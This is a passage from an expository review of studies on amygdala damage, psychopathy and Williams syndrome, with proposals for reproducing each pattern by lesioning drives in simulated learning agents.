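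Behavioural tests of the South African women showed heightened fear responses and high rates of anxiety, although van Honk's group had expected them to be fearless like S.M. *The human amygdala parametrically encodes the intensity of specific facial emotions* mentions that fear may be similarly exaggerated in three other patients, whose damage was mostly basolateral. The South African women also perceive emotions at least as well as controls, whereas S.M. cannot reliably recognise a frightened face.

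A plausible explanation is that the basolateral part normally restrains the central-medial part, which drives fast defensive reactions such as freezing. Losing only the basolateral part would then strengthen those reactions, while losing both parts, as S.M. did, would stop sights and sounds from triggering them. *The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape* (Terburg, Scheggia and colleagues, 2018), which compared the patients with rats whose basolateral amygdala was silenced, gives this explanation some support. The paper concludes that rapid escape depends on the basolateral part, so an animal or person without it may be more fearful yet worse at getting away.

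The comparison between S.M. and the South African women is confounded because the women have a mutation found only in their region and their lives differ from S.M.'s in many other ways. Rosenberger and colleagues also point out that nobody seems to have damage restricted to the central-medial part of the amygdala. Without such a patient, researchers cannot complete a double dissociation. They could give a simulated agent that lesion, but they would have no human result to compare it with.

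A program that represents the amygdala as one component can't reproduce this difference. It needs at least two: a fast one that reacts to threats and a slower one that weighs outcomes and restrains the first.

### What Byrnes's account predicts

Byrnes puts the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem and some of the learned predictors in the amygdala. If he is right, people without an amygdala should keep their innate reactions, but some learned or absent cues should no longer trigger them.

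The carbon dioxide experiment fits this very well, though it concerns fear and not a social drive. The patients panicked when their bodies signalled suffocation, but the mask and the preparations did not worry them. Feinstein and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that S.M.'s lesion disconnects her sensory cortex from the fear circuits in her brainstem and hypothalamus, all of which are intact, and that danger signals from inside the body would reach those circuits by another route.

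S.M.'s behaviour with the tarantula is harder to explain on Byrnes's account. Byrnes also proposes that the brainstem has its own visual detectors, and the sight of a spider is one of his examples of something that might feel bad. If such a detector works without the amygdala, S.M. should have felt at least some alarm. The detector may be weak in people, or its signal may have to pass through the amygdala.

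For social drives, the account predicts that patients will still sympathise with someone suffering in front of them but will have a weaker sense of who matters. S.M. once gave her only coat and scarf to a homeless man in winter, which suggests that her sympathy survived, although one story proves little. Her indifference to whether she was standing near a stranger or someone she knew fits the prediction of a weaker sense of who matters, as does the South African women's equal effort for strangers and loved ones. Their steeply declining generosity in the sharing task does not fit it. Byrnes could reply that sympathy for recipients who are not in the room depends more on the lost predictors, but that reply would also apply to the effort task, where the women did not favour loved ones.

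In the trolley dilemmas, the thought of killing an imagined victim distressed the patients too much for them to act. An imagined victim is an absent person, so the predictor that responds to absent people is probably not in the basolateral amygdala, or not only there. Byrnes had already listed the lateral septum and nucleus accumbens as alternative locations.

### What Blair's account predicts

In Blair's 2007 account, the amygdala learns to associate harmful acts with the victim's distress, so a child without a working amygdala should grow up without the usual aversion to harming people. The prediction for adults depends on where the brain stores this association. If the amygdala stores it, losing the amygdala at any age should remove the aversion. If the amygdala only helps to form the association and another area stores it, someone who loses the amygdala as an adult should keep the aversion.

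S.M.'s normal judgements about frightening people suggest that the knowledge behind them is stored outside the amygdala. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* makes a similar argument about faces. Patients whose amygdala is damaged later in life recognise fear normally, which would make sense if people need the amygdala to acquire such knowledge but not to retrieve it.

The sources disagree about when S.M. lost her amygdala. Georgetown University says researchers believe it was intact when she was a child, and the University of Iowa dates her loss of fear to adolescence. But according to the review of prejudice studies, her damage arose "very early in life". If her amygdala worked through childhood, she had time to learn that harming people is bad, and her case doesn't test Blair's prediction about early loss. If she lost it very early, she learned this without an amygdala,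 which would be a serious problem for the account.

The basolateral patients are also difficult to model because, in the learning rule based on Blair's theory, a lesion can prevent an aversion to harm or freeze it at its present strength, but cannot make it excessive. Van Honk and colleagues propose that the basolateral amygdala normally holds back both the central-medial part and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception*, a scanning study of five patients and 12 controls, did find more prefrontal activity in the patients when they looked at threatening people. A programmer could add this restraint to Blair's model, but would then be testing a modified theory.

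### Amygdala damage without psychopathy

People with psychopathy and people with amygdala damage share several problems with fear. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists weak startle responses, poor learning from unpleasant events and difficulty recognising fearful faces in both. These similarities might lead one to expect S.M. to be callous as well.

Lilienfeld, Sauvigné and colleagues (2018), in *Potential effects of severe bilateral amygdala damage on psychopathic personality features*, measured psychopathic traits in the patient S.M. Compared with population norms, she was low in fear and self-control and high in heroism, but her scores for coldheartedness and meanness were not raised. The researchers concluded that a severe lack of fear may not be enough to produce psychopathy, though it could still be necessary.

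*Altered experience of emotion following bilateral amygdala damage* (2007) reports that two clinical psychologists interviewed S.M. without knowing her history. Both found that she had a normal range of emotion, and neither thought she needed a psychiatric diagnosis, but both noticed how little distrust she had. She has no criminal convictions, though she has been the victim of many crimes.

S.M.'s ratings of her own guilt and shame fit this pattern less well. Over three months, Feinstein and colleagues prompted her at random moments to rate her feelings on 50 words. She consistently gave the lowest rating to only six, which were "guilty," "ashamed" and four words for fear. A lack of guilt is a core feature of psychopathy, but the researchers collected no such ratings from healthy people, who may also report little guilt at random moments. *The Role of Amygdala in Self-Conscious Emotions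 in a Patient* describes another patient, with damage to both amygdalas and the surrounding tissue, who felt less shame than usual and was poor at noticing when someone broke a social rule. The study's explanation is that the patient missed the cues for shame but could still feel it.

Marsh attributes the difference between S.M. and people with psychopathy to development, since people with psychopathy have amygdala problems from very early childhood. The monkeys with lesions in infancy provide only limited support for this explanation, because they became more afraid of other monkeys and stayed interested in them. No patient described here is known to have had a complete amygdala lesion since birth, so the explanation remains untested in people.

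An experimenter who expects amygdala damage to cause psychopathy could therefore score the comparison backwards, because an agent that becomes callous after losing its amygdala-like predictors late in training does not match S.M.

### Tasks for a damaged agent

Yoshida and Man's agents, which read hunger from five numbers that represent a facial expression, could be adapted to test S.M.'s problem with faces. The agent would see only two of the numbers at a time and choose where to look. One number would carry most of the information about fear, and after the lesion the experimenter would force that number into view. If the agent's accuracy recovers, the lesion has affected where it looks. If it doesn't, the lesion has damaged the agent's ability to interpret what it sees, which is a different fault from S.M.'s.

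The carbon dioxide test needs an agent with an internal oxygen level and an innate punishment when the level falls. A red valve appears shortly before each fall, so an intact agent learns to avoid the valve. An agent like S.M. should ignore the valve and still react violently when its oxygen runs low.

S.M. and the basolateral group need separate columns in the profile. A dash means that the studies above give no result.

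| Ability | S.M. | Basolateral group | Task for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fear in faces | Impaired, but normal when told to look at the eyes | Spared | Read a partly visible expression, first freely and then with the informative part in view |
| Predicting fear from a description | Impaired; anger, disgust and happiness largely spared | – | Predict a partner's state from an event that is about to happen to it |
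| Fear of visible threats | Almost absent | Heightened | Collect food near a visible hazard |
| Fear of danger inside the body | Spared, perhaps heightened | – | React to a sudden fall in oxygen |
| Keeping a distance from others | Reduced, and the same for everyone | – | Choose how closely to approach familiar and unfamiliar agents |
| Treating it as wrong to frighten others | Spared | – | Give up food when taking it would frighten a partner |
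| Warmth towards others | Spared on measures of coldheartedness and meanness | – | Feed a hungry partner that cannot repay |
| Adjusting to a partner's trustworthiness | – | Impaired | Invest repeatedly with a generous and a selfish partner |
| Learning from non-social gains | – | Spared | Choose a box that usually pays |
| Learning from non-social losses | – | Impaired | Avoid a box that usually costs |
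| Sacrificing one to save many | – | Almost absent | Harm one partner to protect N others, with N rising |
| Sharing one's own resources | – | Reduced, with a steeper fall for distant people | Divide food with partners of different familiarity |
| Favouring close people when working for others | – | Absent | Press a lever to feed familiar and unfamiliar partners |

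## The pattern in psychopathy

Clinicians identify psychopathy by scoring a person's character and history, and researchers then look for laboratory tasks on which high scorers differ from other people. A simulated agent has no life history to score, so the pattern it should match has to come from high scorers' results on those tasks.

### Diagnosis by checklist

The standard test for psychopathy is the psychologist Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist–Revised. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30 out of 40. According to van Dongen, about 1 per cent of the general population has a psychopathic personality, compared with 20 to 30 per cent of prisoners.

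The items form two broad factors. The first covers callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the second covers impulsive, irresponsible and antisocial behaviour. Two people can therefore reach 30 with quite different traits. An experimenter who damages a social drive should try to match the first factor, because losing concern for others would not obviously make an agent impulsive.

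The checklist also counts lack of empathy as a symptom, so if high scorers say in a questionnaire that they feel little for others, the result partly repeats the diagnosis. Measurements of the body, the brain and choices in a task are more informative.

### Responses to another person's distress

In 1997 Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 prisoners with psychopathy and 18 other prisoners and measured how much the prisoners sweated. Those with psychopathy responded less to pictures of people in distress, but the groups did not differ in their response to threatening or neutral pictures. A general loss of bodily arousal should have weakened the response to threats as well.

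A larger study of facial muscles found no such difference. In *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, Künecke, Mokros and colleagues (2018) recorded activity in the muscle that lowers the eyebrows in 261 men as they watched faces turn angry, happy or sad. People tend to copy the expressions they see, and those who do it more tend to be more empathic. The researchers expected offenders with high psychopathy scores to respond less to happy and sad faces, but the responses of these offenders, other offenders and men from outside prison did not differ significantly. The study did not test fear, because this muscle doesn't respond to it reliably.

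The men also had to name each emotion, which directed their attention to the expressions. This could have removed any difference that would appear in casual viewing.

Evidence is mixed on whether people with psychopathy are worse at recognising emotions. Künecke and colleagues describe three meta-analyses. One found that antisocial people were poor at recognising fear and sadness, but that those with psychopathy were no worse than other antisocial people. Another found weak deficits in people with psychopathy for fear, happiness and sadness, and the third found broader deficits. Several individual studies found no deficit, and in a few the people with psychopathy did better. A lesioned agent would fit this evidence if it read its partner's expressions normally or slightly worse than before, but not if it could no longer read them at all.

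### Spontaneous and deliberate empathy

People with psychopathy apparently have weaker brain responses to other people's experiences unless they are asked to empathize. In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 controls as they watched clips of hands touching, some of them painful. The participants later experienced similar contact themselves so that the researchers could identify the brain regions involved in each kind of experience. When participants simply watched the clips, those regions were less active in the offenders than in the controls. When the researchers told everyone to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling, the offenders' responses were close to normal.

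*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* takes this as a sign that people with psychopathy can work out what others feel but do not do so automatically. The review calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because the only evidence is brain activity. An offender whose brain responds normally on request may still not care what others feel.

*An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reported a less encouraging result from 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the checklist. The high scorers responded typically when they imagined an injury happening to themselves, but atypically when they imagined it happening to somebody else. So an instruction to imagine another person's pain does not always restore the normal response. The two studies used different clips, instructions and analyses,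 and nobody has shown which difference matters.

Another test of automatic responses shows a cartoon figure in a room with dots on the walls. Participants report either how many dots they see or how many the figure sees. Most people are slower to report their own count when the figure sees a different number, even though its view is irrelevant. Drayton and colleagues (2018) gave this task to 106 male prisoners and found that the higher a man's checklist score, the less the figure's view slowed him down. When high scorers reported the figure's count, their own view interfered about as much as it did for everyone else.

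That looks like weak automatic perspective-taking, but the task may not measure perspective-taking. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos, 2018) used a related task and found equally strong interference in social and non-social conditions. Perhaps a figure facing one way draws attention in that direction. If so, Drayton's high scorers may have been harder to distract but no different in how they thought about other minds.

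*Rational, emotional, or both?* describes a consistent pattern across several kinds of task. People with strong psychopathic traits do as well as others when they are explicitly asked to take another person's perspective, but considerably worse when they are not.

### Boys with psychopathic tendencies and boys with autism

Comparing psychopathy with autism can show whether caring about others and understanding them can be impaired separately. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Based on teachers' ratings, 21 had psychopathic tendencies (severe conduct problems together with callousness) and 23 had conduct problems but less callousness. Another 21 had been diagnosed with autism, and 31 formed a comparison group.

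The boys read short stories about aggression and rated how much they would care about the results. When the aggression was a way of getting something, boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less about making the victim feel bad and more about being "boss" than the comparison boys did. They also expected to feel less fear in frightening situations. Boys with autism did not differ from the comparison group on these measures.

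Jones and colleagues tested whether the boys understood other people's thoughts by asking them where a character would look for hidden chocolate, and where one character thought another would look. The boys also described animations in which two triangles seemed to trick or influence each other. The table gives average scores.

| Measure | Maximum | Psychopathic tendencies | Autism | Comparison |
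|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear expected in oneself | 4 | 2.28 | 3.09 | 2.90 |
| Guilt expected in oneself | 4 | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.35 |
| Questions about false beliefs | 14 | 14.00 | 13.2 | 13.93 |
| Intentions seen in animations | 20 | 12.26 | 11.19 | 13.75 |

This comes close to a double dissociation of affective and cognitive empathy. The boys with autism did worse than the comparison group on both tests of understanding, while the boys with psychopathic tendencies did not do significantly worse on either. However, the false-belief test was so easy that every boy with psychopathic tendencies got full marks, and even the autistic group lost less than a point on average. In the animation task, the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. The difference in guilt was not significant, though boys may hide a lack of guilt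 when asked directly.

The stories included how the victim felt, so boys with autism did not have to work it out. This was a good way to separate caring about the victim's feelings from understanding them. A simulated version also needs to give the agent its partner's state, because an agent that cannot read that state may otherwise look callous.

The boys with conduct problems alone resembled the comparison group throughout, which suggests that antisocial behaviour does not by itself explain the lack of concern. But their conduct problems were milder, so Jones and colleagues could not rule out severity as the cause.

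*The relationship between psychopathy and autism* describes the same contrast in later research and adds that autistic people may hurt others unintentionally because they misread them. Jones and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which children with both autism and psychopathic tendencies had trouble with both kinds of empathy. An experimenter could imitate this by damaging both an agent's concern for its partner and its ability to predict the partner, then checking whether the combined impairment equals the sum of the two separate ones.

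### Learning from punishment

Among the best-known findings about psychopathy is that people with it have trouble avoiding choices that are punished. In a task that Blair and colleagues published in 2004, participants saw one of eight numbers at a time and could press a key or not. Pressing for four of the numbers won points, and pressing for the other four lost between 1 and 2,000 points. Participants with psychopathy learned to press for the winning numbers as well as the other participants did. But they pressed more often for the losing numbers, and they did not make fewer of these mistakes as the losses grew.

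The cause could lie in how much punishment hurts, how fast people learn from it, or how much they use what they have learned. Counting mistakes cannot distinguish between these. Researchers can instead fit a learning model to a person's choices by finding the settings that make those choices most probable.

Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, used this method with 43 Japanese undergraduates. Each student saw four abstract images, 60 times each, and had to learn whether to press a key for each one. Two images offered a gain of 10 yen, and two threatened a loss of 10 yen. The correct response brought the better result 80 per cent of the time. The core of the model is the rule

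Q ← Q + ε × (ρr − Q)

where Q is the learned value of an action, r is the outcome (+1, 0 or −1), ρ is how much outcomes matter to the student and ε is the speed of learning. Oba and colleagues estimated four separate values of ε, for outcomes that were better or worse than expected, with images that offered gains or threatened losses.

Students with high and low psychopathy scores made about the same number of mistakes, and ρ did not differ either. But high scorers learned more slowly when an expected loss did not occur, with an average learning rate ε of 0.33, compared with 0.49 in low scorers. At these rates, three avoided losses in a row would raise an expected value of −0.6 to about −0.18 in a high scorer and −0.08 in a low scorer.

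In this experiment, high scorers learned no less from the losses themselves than low scorers did, contrary to the obvious prediction that psychopathy makes people learn slowly from punishment.

A second experiment with 55 students gave only partial support. Psychopathy scores had almost no overall relation to learning from avoided losses. Higher callousness went with slower learning only in students with low scores for impulsive traits. Among anxious students, callousness also went with faster learning from losses, the opposite of what most theories of psychopathy predict. Oba and colleagues tested 21 combinations of traits and settings, and three were significant at the usual threshold, when about one would be expected by chance.

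*Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* (Brazil, Hunt and colleagues, 2013) measured how much people used what they had learned. Thirty-six women chose 290 times between a blue and a green rectangle, each with some chance of paying out. A partner behind a screen appeared to give advice, but a computer generated it. The reliability of the colours and of the advice changed independently, so the women had to keep track of both.

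Brazil and colleagues assumed that everyone tracked these probabilities in the same way. They then estimated a number γ for each source, which determines how strongly a tracked probability p affects choice:

p(used) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(p − 0.5)))

If advice is right 70 per cent of the time, a woman with γ = 10 treats it as 88 per cent reliable, and one with γ = 2 treats it as 60 per cent reliable. Women who thought themselves good at manipulating others, and those with little anxiety, made less use of advice. Women who were more fearless, or who had more trait anxiety, made less use of the colours' past record.

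The learning rule based on Blair's theory includes α, the speed of learning, and g, the influence of what a person has learned. Oba and colleagues estimated something like α, and Brazil and colleagues estimated something like g. Both studies used money or points, so neither shows how people learn from another person's distress. An experimenter could fit both kinds of model to a damaged agent's choices and check whether the method identifies the lesion. If it doesn't, its results in people deserve less trust.

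### What student samples can stand for

Oba's high-scoring group averaged 42.8 on a questionnaire scale from 16 to 64, only slightly above the midpoint. These students had stronger callous traits than their classmates, but nobody interviewed them for psychopathy or checked their records. Brazil and colleagues recruited women from the general population through websites, and excluded the four male participants because there were too few of them.

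Such samples can show whether a learning difference accompanies psychopathic traits across the ordinary range. They also avoid some complications of prison research, such as long-term drug use and the effects of imprisonment. But they cannot show how someone with a checklist score of 30 learns, since a relationship may change at the extreme or appear only there. An agent with a complete lesion therefore shouldn't be scored against these samples, though one with a small reduction in a drive would be a fairer match.

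Different psychopathic traits may also have different effects on learning. PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* reports that, among healthy adults, those who lacked empathy reacted little to punishment and were driven more by reward. The researchers concluded that not everyone with psychopathic traits is insensitive to punishment. Oba and colleagues note that in offenders, too, the deficit has often appeared mainly in people with low anxiety.

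### Disputed parts of the pattern

Blair's early finding that people with psychopathy distinguish poorly between harmful acts and breaches of convention has not held up well. Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 prisoners a version of Blair's task that forced them to sort acts into the two kinds, which made strategic answers harder to give. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, although scores on some narrower groups of checklist items did. People with psychopathy may recognise that an act is wrong and still do it. *Rational, emotional, or both?* bases this distinction between judging and acting on studies of moral judgement and choice. An agent's actions are therefore a better test than any moral judgement it reports.

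The amygdala's role is also in doubt. Deming and colleagues (2022) reviewed the brain-scanning studies and found that amygdala results in psychopathy replicate poorly. Künecke and colleagues list several studies that found a smaller amygdala or a weaker response to emotional faces, which would support Blair's account. But a list of positive results doesn't show that such results are reliable, especially if negative ones are less likely to be published. Künecke and colleagues also concluded that their own finding challenges theories built on weak emotional responses.

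Dolan's *What if psychopathic behavior stems from a surprisingly basic physical glitch?* (2026) describes a recent review that links psychopathy to faults in the brain systems that sense and regulate the body's internal state. This would fit Byrnes's circuit, in which an observer reads another person's feelings through a model of his own feelings. But it is a proposal from a review, and far from a demonstrated cause.

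The dispute over the amygdala matters less to a simulation than it may seem, because a programmer can stop an agent from learning that harm is bad without deciding where in the brain this learning happens. The lesioned agent then has to match the behaviour of people with psychopathy, and Deming's review doesn't change the findings about that behaviour.

### Four candidate lesions

Since removing any factor from the formula for Byrnes's circuit produces the same indifference, the choice between lesions depends on what each one spares.

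Byrnes favors the theory that low arousal is the root of what he calls sociopathy. Lowering the gain on arousal (A) would weaken every reward that depends on other people but leave hunger at full strength. It would also spare knowledge of other people's feelings, since arousal only scales the reaction to them. The normal skin response to threatening pictures is hard to reconcile with this theory. Byrnes could restrict the loss to arousal that people evoke, but then the theory would not explain poor learning from lost points. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he suspects that arousal amplifies good and bad outcomes of every kind. If so, low arousal should also have weakened learning from gains, but that learning was normal in Blair's task.

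A weak innate detector of people would leave the flag off much of the time. The agent would overlook a partner at the edge of its view but could still respond when something else brought the partner to mind. This fits the weak spontaneous responses and their recovery on instruction. However, it also predicts that sympathy would return face to face, where cues such as eye contact and a nearby voice are strongest, but people with psychopathy can be charming at close range without becoming kind.

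Breaking the predictor that reads feelings from the bodily model would stop another person's distress from reaching the innate circuit. The agent could still know that its partner was upset, because that knowledge belongs to the learned model of the world, and could even use it to manipulate the partner. This explains very well how someone can know about distress without caring, but complete removal of the predictor is hard to reconcile with Meffert's result.

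An agent with reduced attention to distress has working mechanisms but seldom applies them to a suffering partner. The psychologist Joseph Newman and his colleagues proposed a related theory, the response modulation hypothesis, that people with psychopathy disregard warning signs while they pursue a goal. An advantage of this theory is that it covers both lost points and other people's distress. It predicts that abilities will be spared whenever a task directs attention to them, and that concern will recover too.

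A simple formula shows why recovery on instruction counts against removal:

response = a × g × s

Here s is the strength of the other person's distress, g is the gain of the part that reads it, and a is attention, from 0 to 1. Suppose a healthy observer has a = 0.8 and g = 1, and an instruction raises a to 1 in everyone.

| Observer | Spontaneous response | Response on instruction |
|---|---|---|
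| Healthy (a = 0.8, g = 1) | 0.8s | 1.0s |
| Low attention (a = 0.3, g = 1) | 0.3s | 1.0s |
| Low gain (a = 0.8, g = 0.4) | 0.32s | 0.4s |
| Part removed (g = 0) | 0 | 0 |

Attention cannot restore a missing part. Low gain doesn't fit well either, because it leaves the response at 40 per cent of the healthy one in both conditions. The gap could close only if responses have a ceiling that healthy observers reach first. Meffert's result therefore favours reduced attention, while Decety's is closer to low gain.

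The argument has a gap, because it applies only to the parts that produce the response. If k, the strength of the drive, is zero, an agent might read its partner's distress perfectly well but get no reward or punishment from it. Byrnes has suggested, without much confidence, that automatic perspective-taking is a habit people acquire because thinking about others feels good. A child who found it unrewarding would not form the habit but could still take another person's perspective when asked. On this view, a complete loss of the social reward from birth could produce the pattern Meffert found.

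An experimenter can test this by letting two agents choose where to look. One is trained with k = 0 from the start, and the other has k set to 0 after training. If Byrnes is right, the first agent should seldom look at its partner's expression, while the second should look at first and gradually stop. Forcing the expression into view should then restore both agents' reading of it but not their helping. If low attention is the true fault, it should restore both reading and helping. This comparison would also be the most useful one to make in people, because Meffert's instructions changed brain activity but nobody in that study had a chance to help.

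Indifference may also be the wrong trait to reproduce when modeling psychopathy. In questionnaire research, people with stronger psychopathic traits report more enjoyment from treating others callously and less from friendly contact. None of the four lesions makes cruelty rewarding. The experimenter would have to make the friend-or-enemy parameter negative by default to do that.

### Compassion and approval at low arousal

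Byrnes suggests that low arousal favours the wish for approval over compassion, but the idea is unchecked and he calls it "not a strong prediction". Multiplying both rewards by the same smaller A would leave their ratio unchanged, so the prediction depends on weak cues dropping out altogether.

Suppose eye contact produces an arousal of 1.0, a distant cry produces 0.3, and the circuit responds only above 0.2. If the gain falls by half, eye contact still produces 0.5, but the cry produces 0.15 and has no effect. The wish for approval, which relies on cues like eye contact, therefore weakens but survives, while much of the compassion disappears.

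In sociopathy, Byrnes expects the wish for approval to be very weak or absent as well. This is compatible with the prediction about ratios, but it implies that an agent with severely reduced arousal should not crave admiration, although a mildly damaged one might seem vain and rather cold.

The boys' wish to be "boss" does not settle the matter, because dominance differs from approval. In Byrnes's account, a separate drive makes other people's fear or submission rewarding, and arousal scales that reward too. Low arousal should then have made dominance less attractive to these boys, but they valued it more. This is only weak evidence against the low-arousal theory, because the boys were rating imagined situations.

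### Findings and agent tasks

The tasks in the last column assume partners that show their state through an expression, as in Yoshida and Man's experiments.

| Finding in people | How secure it is | Task for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak skin response to others' distress, normal response to threats | Limited: 18 people in each group, and facial muscles show no matching difference | Record arousal when a partner shows distress and when a hazard appears |
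| Little concern for victims | Fairly secure, but partly built into the diagnosis and often based on self-report | Take food from a partner that visibly suffers, with its state stated outright |
| Understanding of others' thoughts spared | Fairly secure when the task asks for it, though some tests are very easy | Predict where a partner will look for food that has been moved |
| Recognition of emotions slightly impaired or normal | Disputed between meta-analyses | Read expressions with increasing amounts of noise |
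| Vicarious response weak spontaneously, near normal on instruction | Uncertain: 18 patients, with a conflicting result in a larger study | Measure the reading of a partner's distress during free foraging, then with the expression forced into view |
| Weak automatic perspective-taking | One study of 106 prisoners; the meaning of the task is disputed | Report a count of food items while a partner, or an arrow, faces a different number |
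| Poor avoidance of punished choices, normal learning from rewards | Fairly secure in offenders, but varies with anxiety and other traits | Learn which of eight levers to press when half of them punish |
| Slower learning from avoided losses | Weak: students only, and the second experiment gave partial support | Fit separate learning speeds to the agent's choices |
| Less use of social advice | Weak: 36 women, linked to manipulation and low anxiety | Choose between two food sources with a partner whose signals vary in reliability |
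| Poor distinction between harm and broken convention | Disputed; total scores did not predict it in 109 prisoners | Switch off all penalties and compare harmful acts with harmless forbidden ones |
| Abnormal amygdala | Disputed; results replicate poorly | None, since the simulation need not fix a location |

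## The pattern in Williams syndrome

Psychopathy and S.M.'s amygdala damage mostly involve losses, which an experimenter can imitate by weakening or removing part of the agent. Williams syndrome also heightens some social tendencies, so a matching agent has to become friendlier than the intact one, and also more afraid of things like loud machines.

### A missing stretch of chromosome 7

The syndrome affects about one baby in 7,500. The deletion on chromosome 7 removes about 25 to 28 genes, and about 95 per cent of patients have lost the same stretch. In *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an average IQ of 50 to 60 and a range of 40 to 100. People with the syndrome are usually better with language than with spatial tasks.

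Because patients still have a second copy of every lost gene, the deletion probably reduces the supply of many proteins without eliminating any. Lowering a drive's gain before training is therefore a closer equivalent than removing the drive. However, no gene corresponds to a single part of Byrnes's circuit, and losing one copy of each of 25 genes could distort several parts at once.

### Friendly, anxious and short of friends

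People with Williams syndrome rate unfamiliar faces as more approachable than others their age do. *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques* describes a study in which they were also more willing to approach faces that looked untrustworthy. *Oxytocin, vasopressin, and Williams syndrome* reports that they look at faces for longer.

People with Williams syndrome respond strongly when somebody is hurt. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* (Foti, Costanzo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which an adult pretended to have a hurt knee. Children with Williams syndrome offered more comfort than typical children or children with Down syndrome. The Down syndrome group is a demanding comparison because *Empathy and response to distress in children with Down syndrome* (2003) reports that these children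 also comfort others more than typical children do. But when the adult asked for help folding a toy tunnel, the children with Williams syndrome helped less than typical children. Folding a tunnel takes spatial skill, so a low score on a helping test like this may reflect poor spatial skill rather than a lack of concern.

This friendliness seldom leads to lasting friendships. Chen and colleagues list possible reasons, including a poor sense of personal space, difficulty with interactive play and few interests in common with other children. A 2026 review, *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome*, warns against mistaking sociability for social competence and describes a subgroup whose communication difficulties overlap with those seen in autism.

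Anxiety in Williams syndrome is mostly about things other than people. Willfors, Riby and colleagues (2021), in *Williams syndrome*, interviewed 24 Swedish patients aged 9 to 53, together with their parents. Fifteen had an anxiety disorder. Eight had a specific phobia, most often of loud noises, such as those from balloons, hand dryers and crying babies. None had a diagnosis of social anxiety disorder. The fear of crying babies matters when scoring a simulated agent, because an agent that flees from a crying partner may look callous when it is only escaping the noise.

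### Threatening faces and threatening scenes

Brain scans show a similar split between people and things. Meyer-Lindenberg, Hariri and colleagues (2005), in *Neural correlates of genetically abnormal social cognition in Williams syndrome*, scanned 13 patients with intelligence in the normal range and controls matched for age, sex and IQ. In one task, participants chose which of two faces showed the same emotion, anger or fear, as a third. In the other, they matched frightening scenes. Both groups did equally well.

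The patients' amygdalas responded less than the controls' to the faces and more to the scenes. Overall amygdala activity was similar in the two groups, so the amygdala was not simply underactive.

A general loss of fear cannot produce this pattern. Suppose an agent's fear is

fear = g(social) × T(social) + g(non-social) × T(non-social)

where each T is the strength of a threat and each g is a gain, equal to 1 in the intact agent. Williams syndrome needs the social gain below 1 and the non-social gain above it. Lowering both would give an agent more like S.M., who stands unusually close to people but was not afraid of snakes either. The monkeys with amygdala lesions from infancy had the reverse of Williams syndrome, with more fear of other monkeys and less of objects.

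Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues propose that both halves of the pattern arise because the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, fails from birth to regulate the amygdala. When the controls looked at faces, activity in the two regions was negatively correlated. In the patients, there was no correlation.

In Williams syndrome, the amygdala responded less to faces. If the orbitofrontal cortex restrains the amygdala, losing that restraint should have made it respond more. The researchers warn, however, that the sign of a link between two areas does not show whether one excites or inhibits the other. Removing a single regulator is an attractive idea for a simulation because it can heighten whatever the regulator restrained, but a programmer would have to guess how the regulator treats faces and scenes differently.

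### Racial and gender stereotypes

Santos and colleagues (2010) tested whether low social fear affects prejudice. According to National Geographic's *Williams syndrome children show no racial stereotypes or social fear*, they showed pictures to 20 white children with the syndrome, aged 7 to 16, and 20 typical white children of similar mental age. The children heard a short story with a positive or negative description and pointed to the person they thought it was about.

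The typical children favoured light-skinned people in 83 per cent of their answers. The children with Williams syndrome did so in 63 per cent, which did not differ significantly from chance, according to The Transmitter's *Williams syndrome precludes racial bias, study finds*. Both groups gave stereotyped answers about gender more than 90 per cent of the time, so the children with the syndrome had learned about at least some social categories.

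The study shows fairly convincingly that children with Williams syndrome have less bias than typical children, but not that they have none. They scored 13 points above the 50 per cent expected by chance, compared with 33 points for typical children, so at face value they kept about two-fifths of the typical bias. A larger sample might have shown that this remaining bias was real. The test also did not let the children answer that either person would fit the story.

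Meyer-Lindenberg, who led the study, argues that racial stereotypes depend partly on social fear. The psychologist David Amodio objects that many other processes could produce the same answers. The Transmitter also mentions evidence that people with damaged amygdalas can still hold negative racial attitudes.

### What mice add

Mice have their own versions of the deleted genes. Researchers most often connect sociability with *GTF2I* (written *Gtf2i* in mice), and mice with only one working copy of it are unusually sociable. Chen and colleagues report that boosting the gene in the hippocampus of mice with the whole deletion partly reversed their excessive sociability. In *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model*, Nygaard, Maloney and colleagues (2023) found that boosting a neighbouring gene had no such effect.

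Sociability does not vary simply with the number of copies of *GTF2I*. *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* (Martin, Iceberg and Allaf, 2017) reports that mice with an extra copy were not less sociable than normal.

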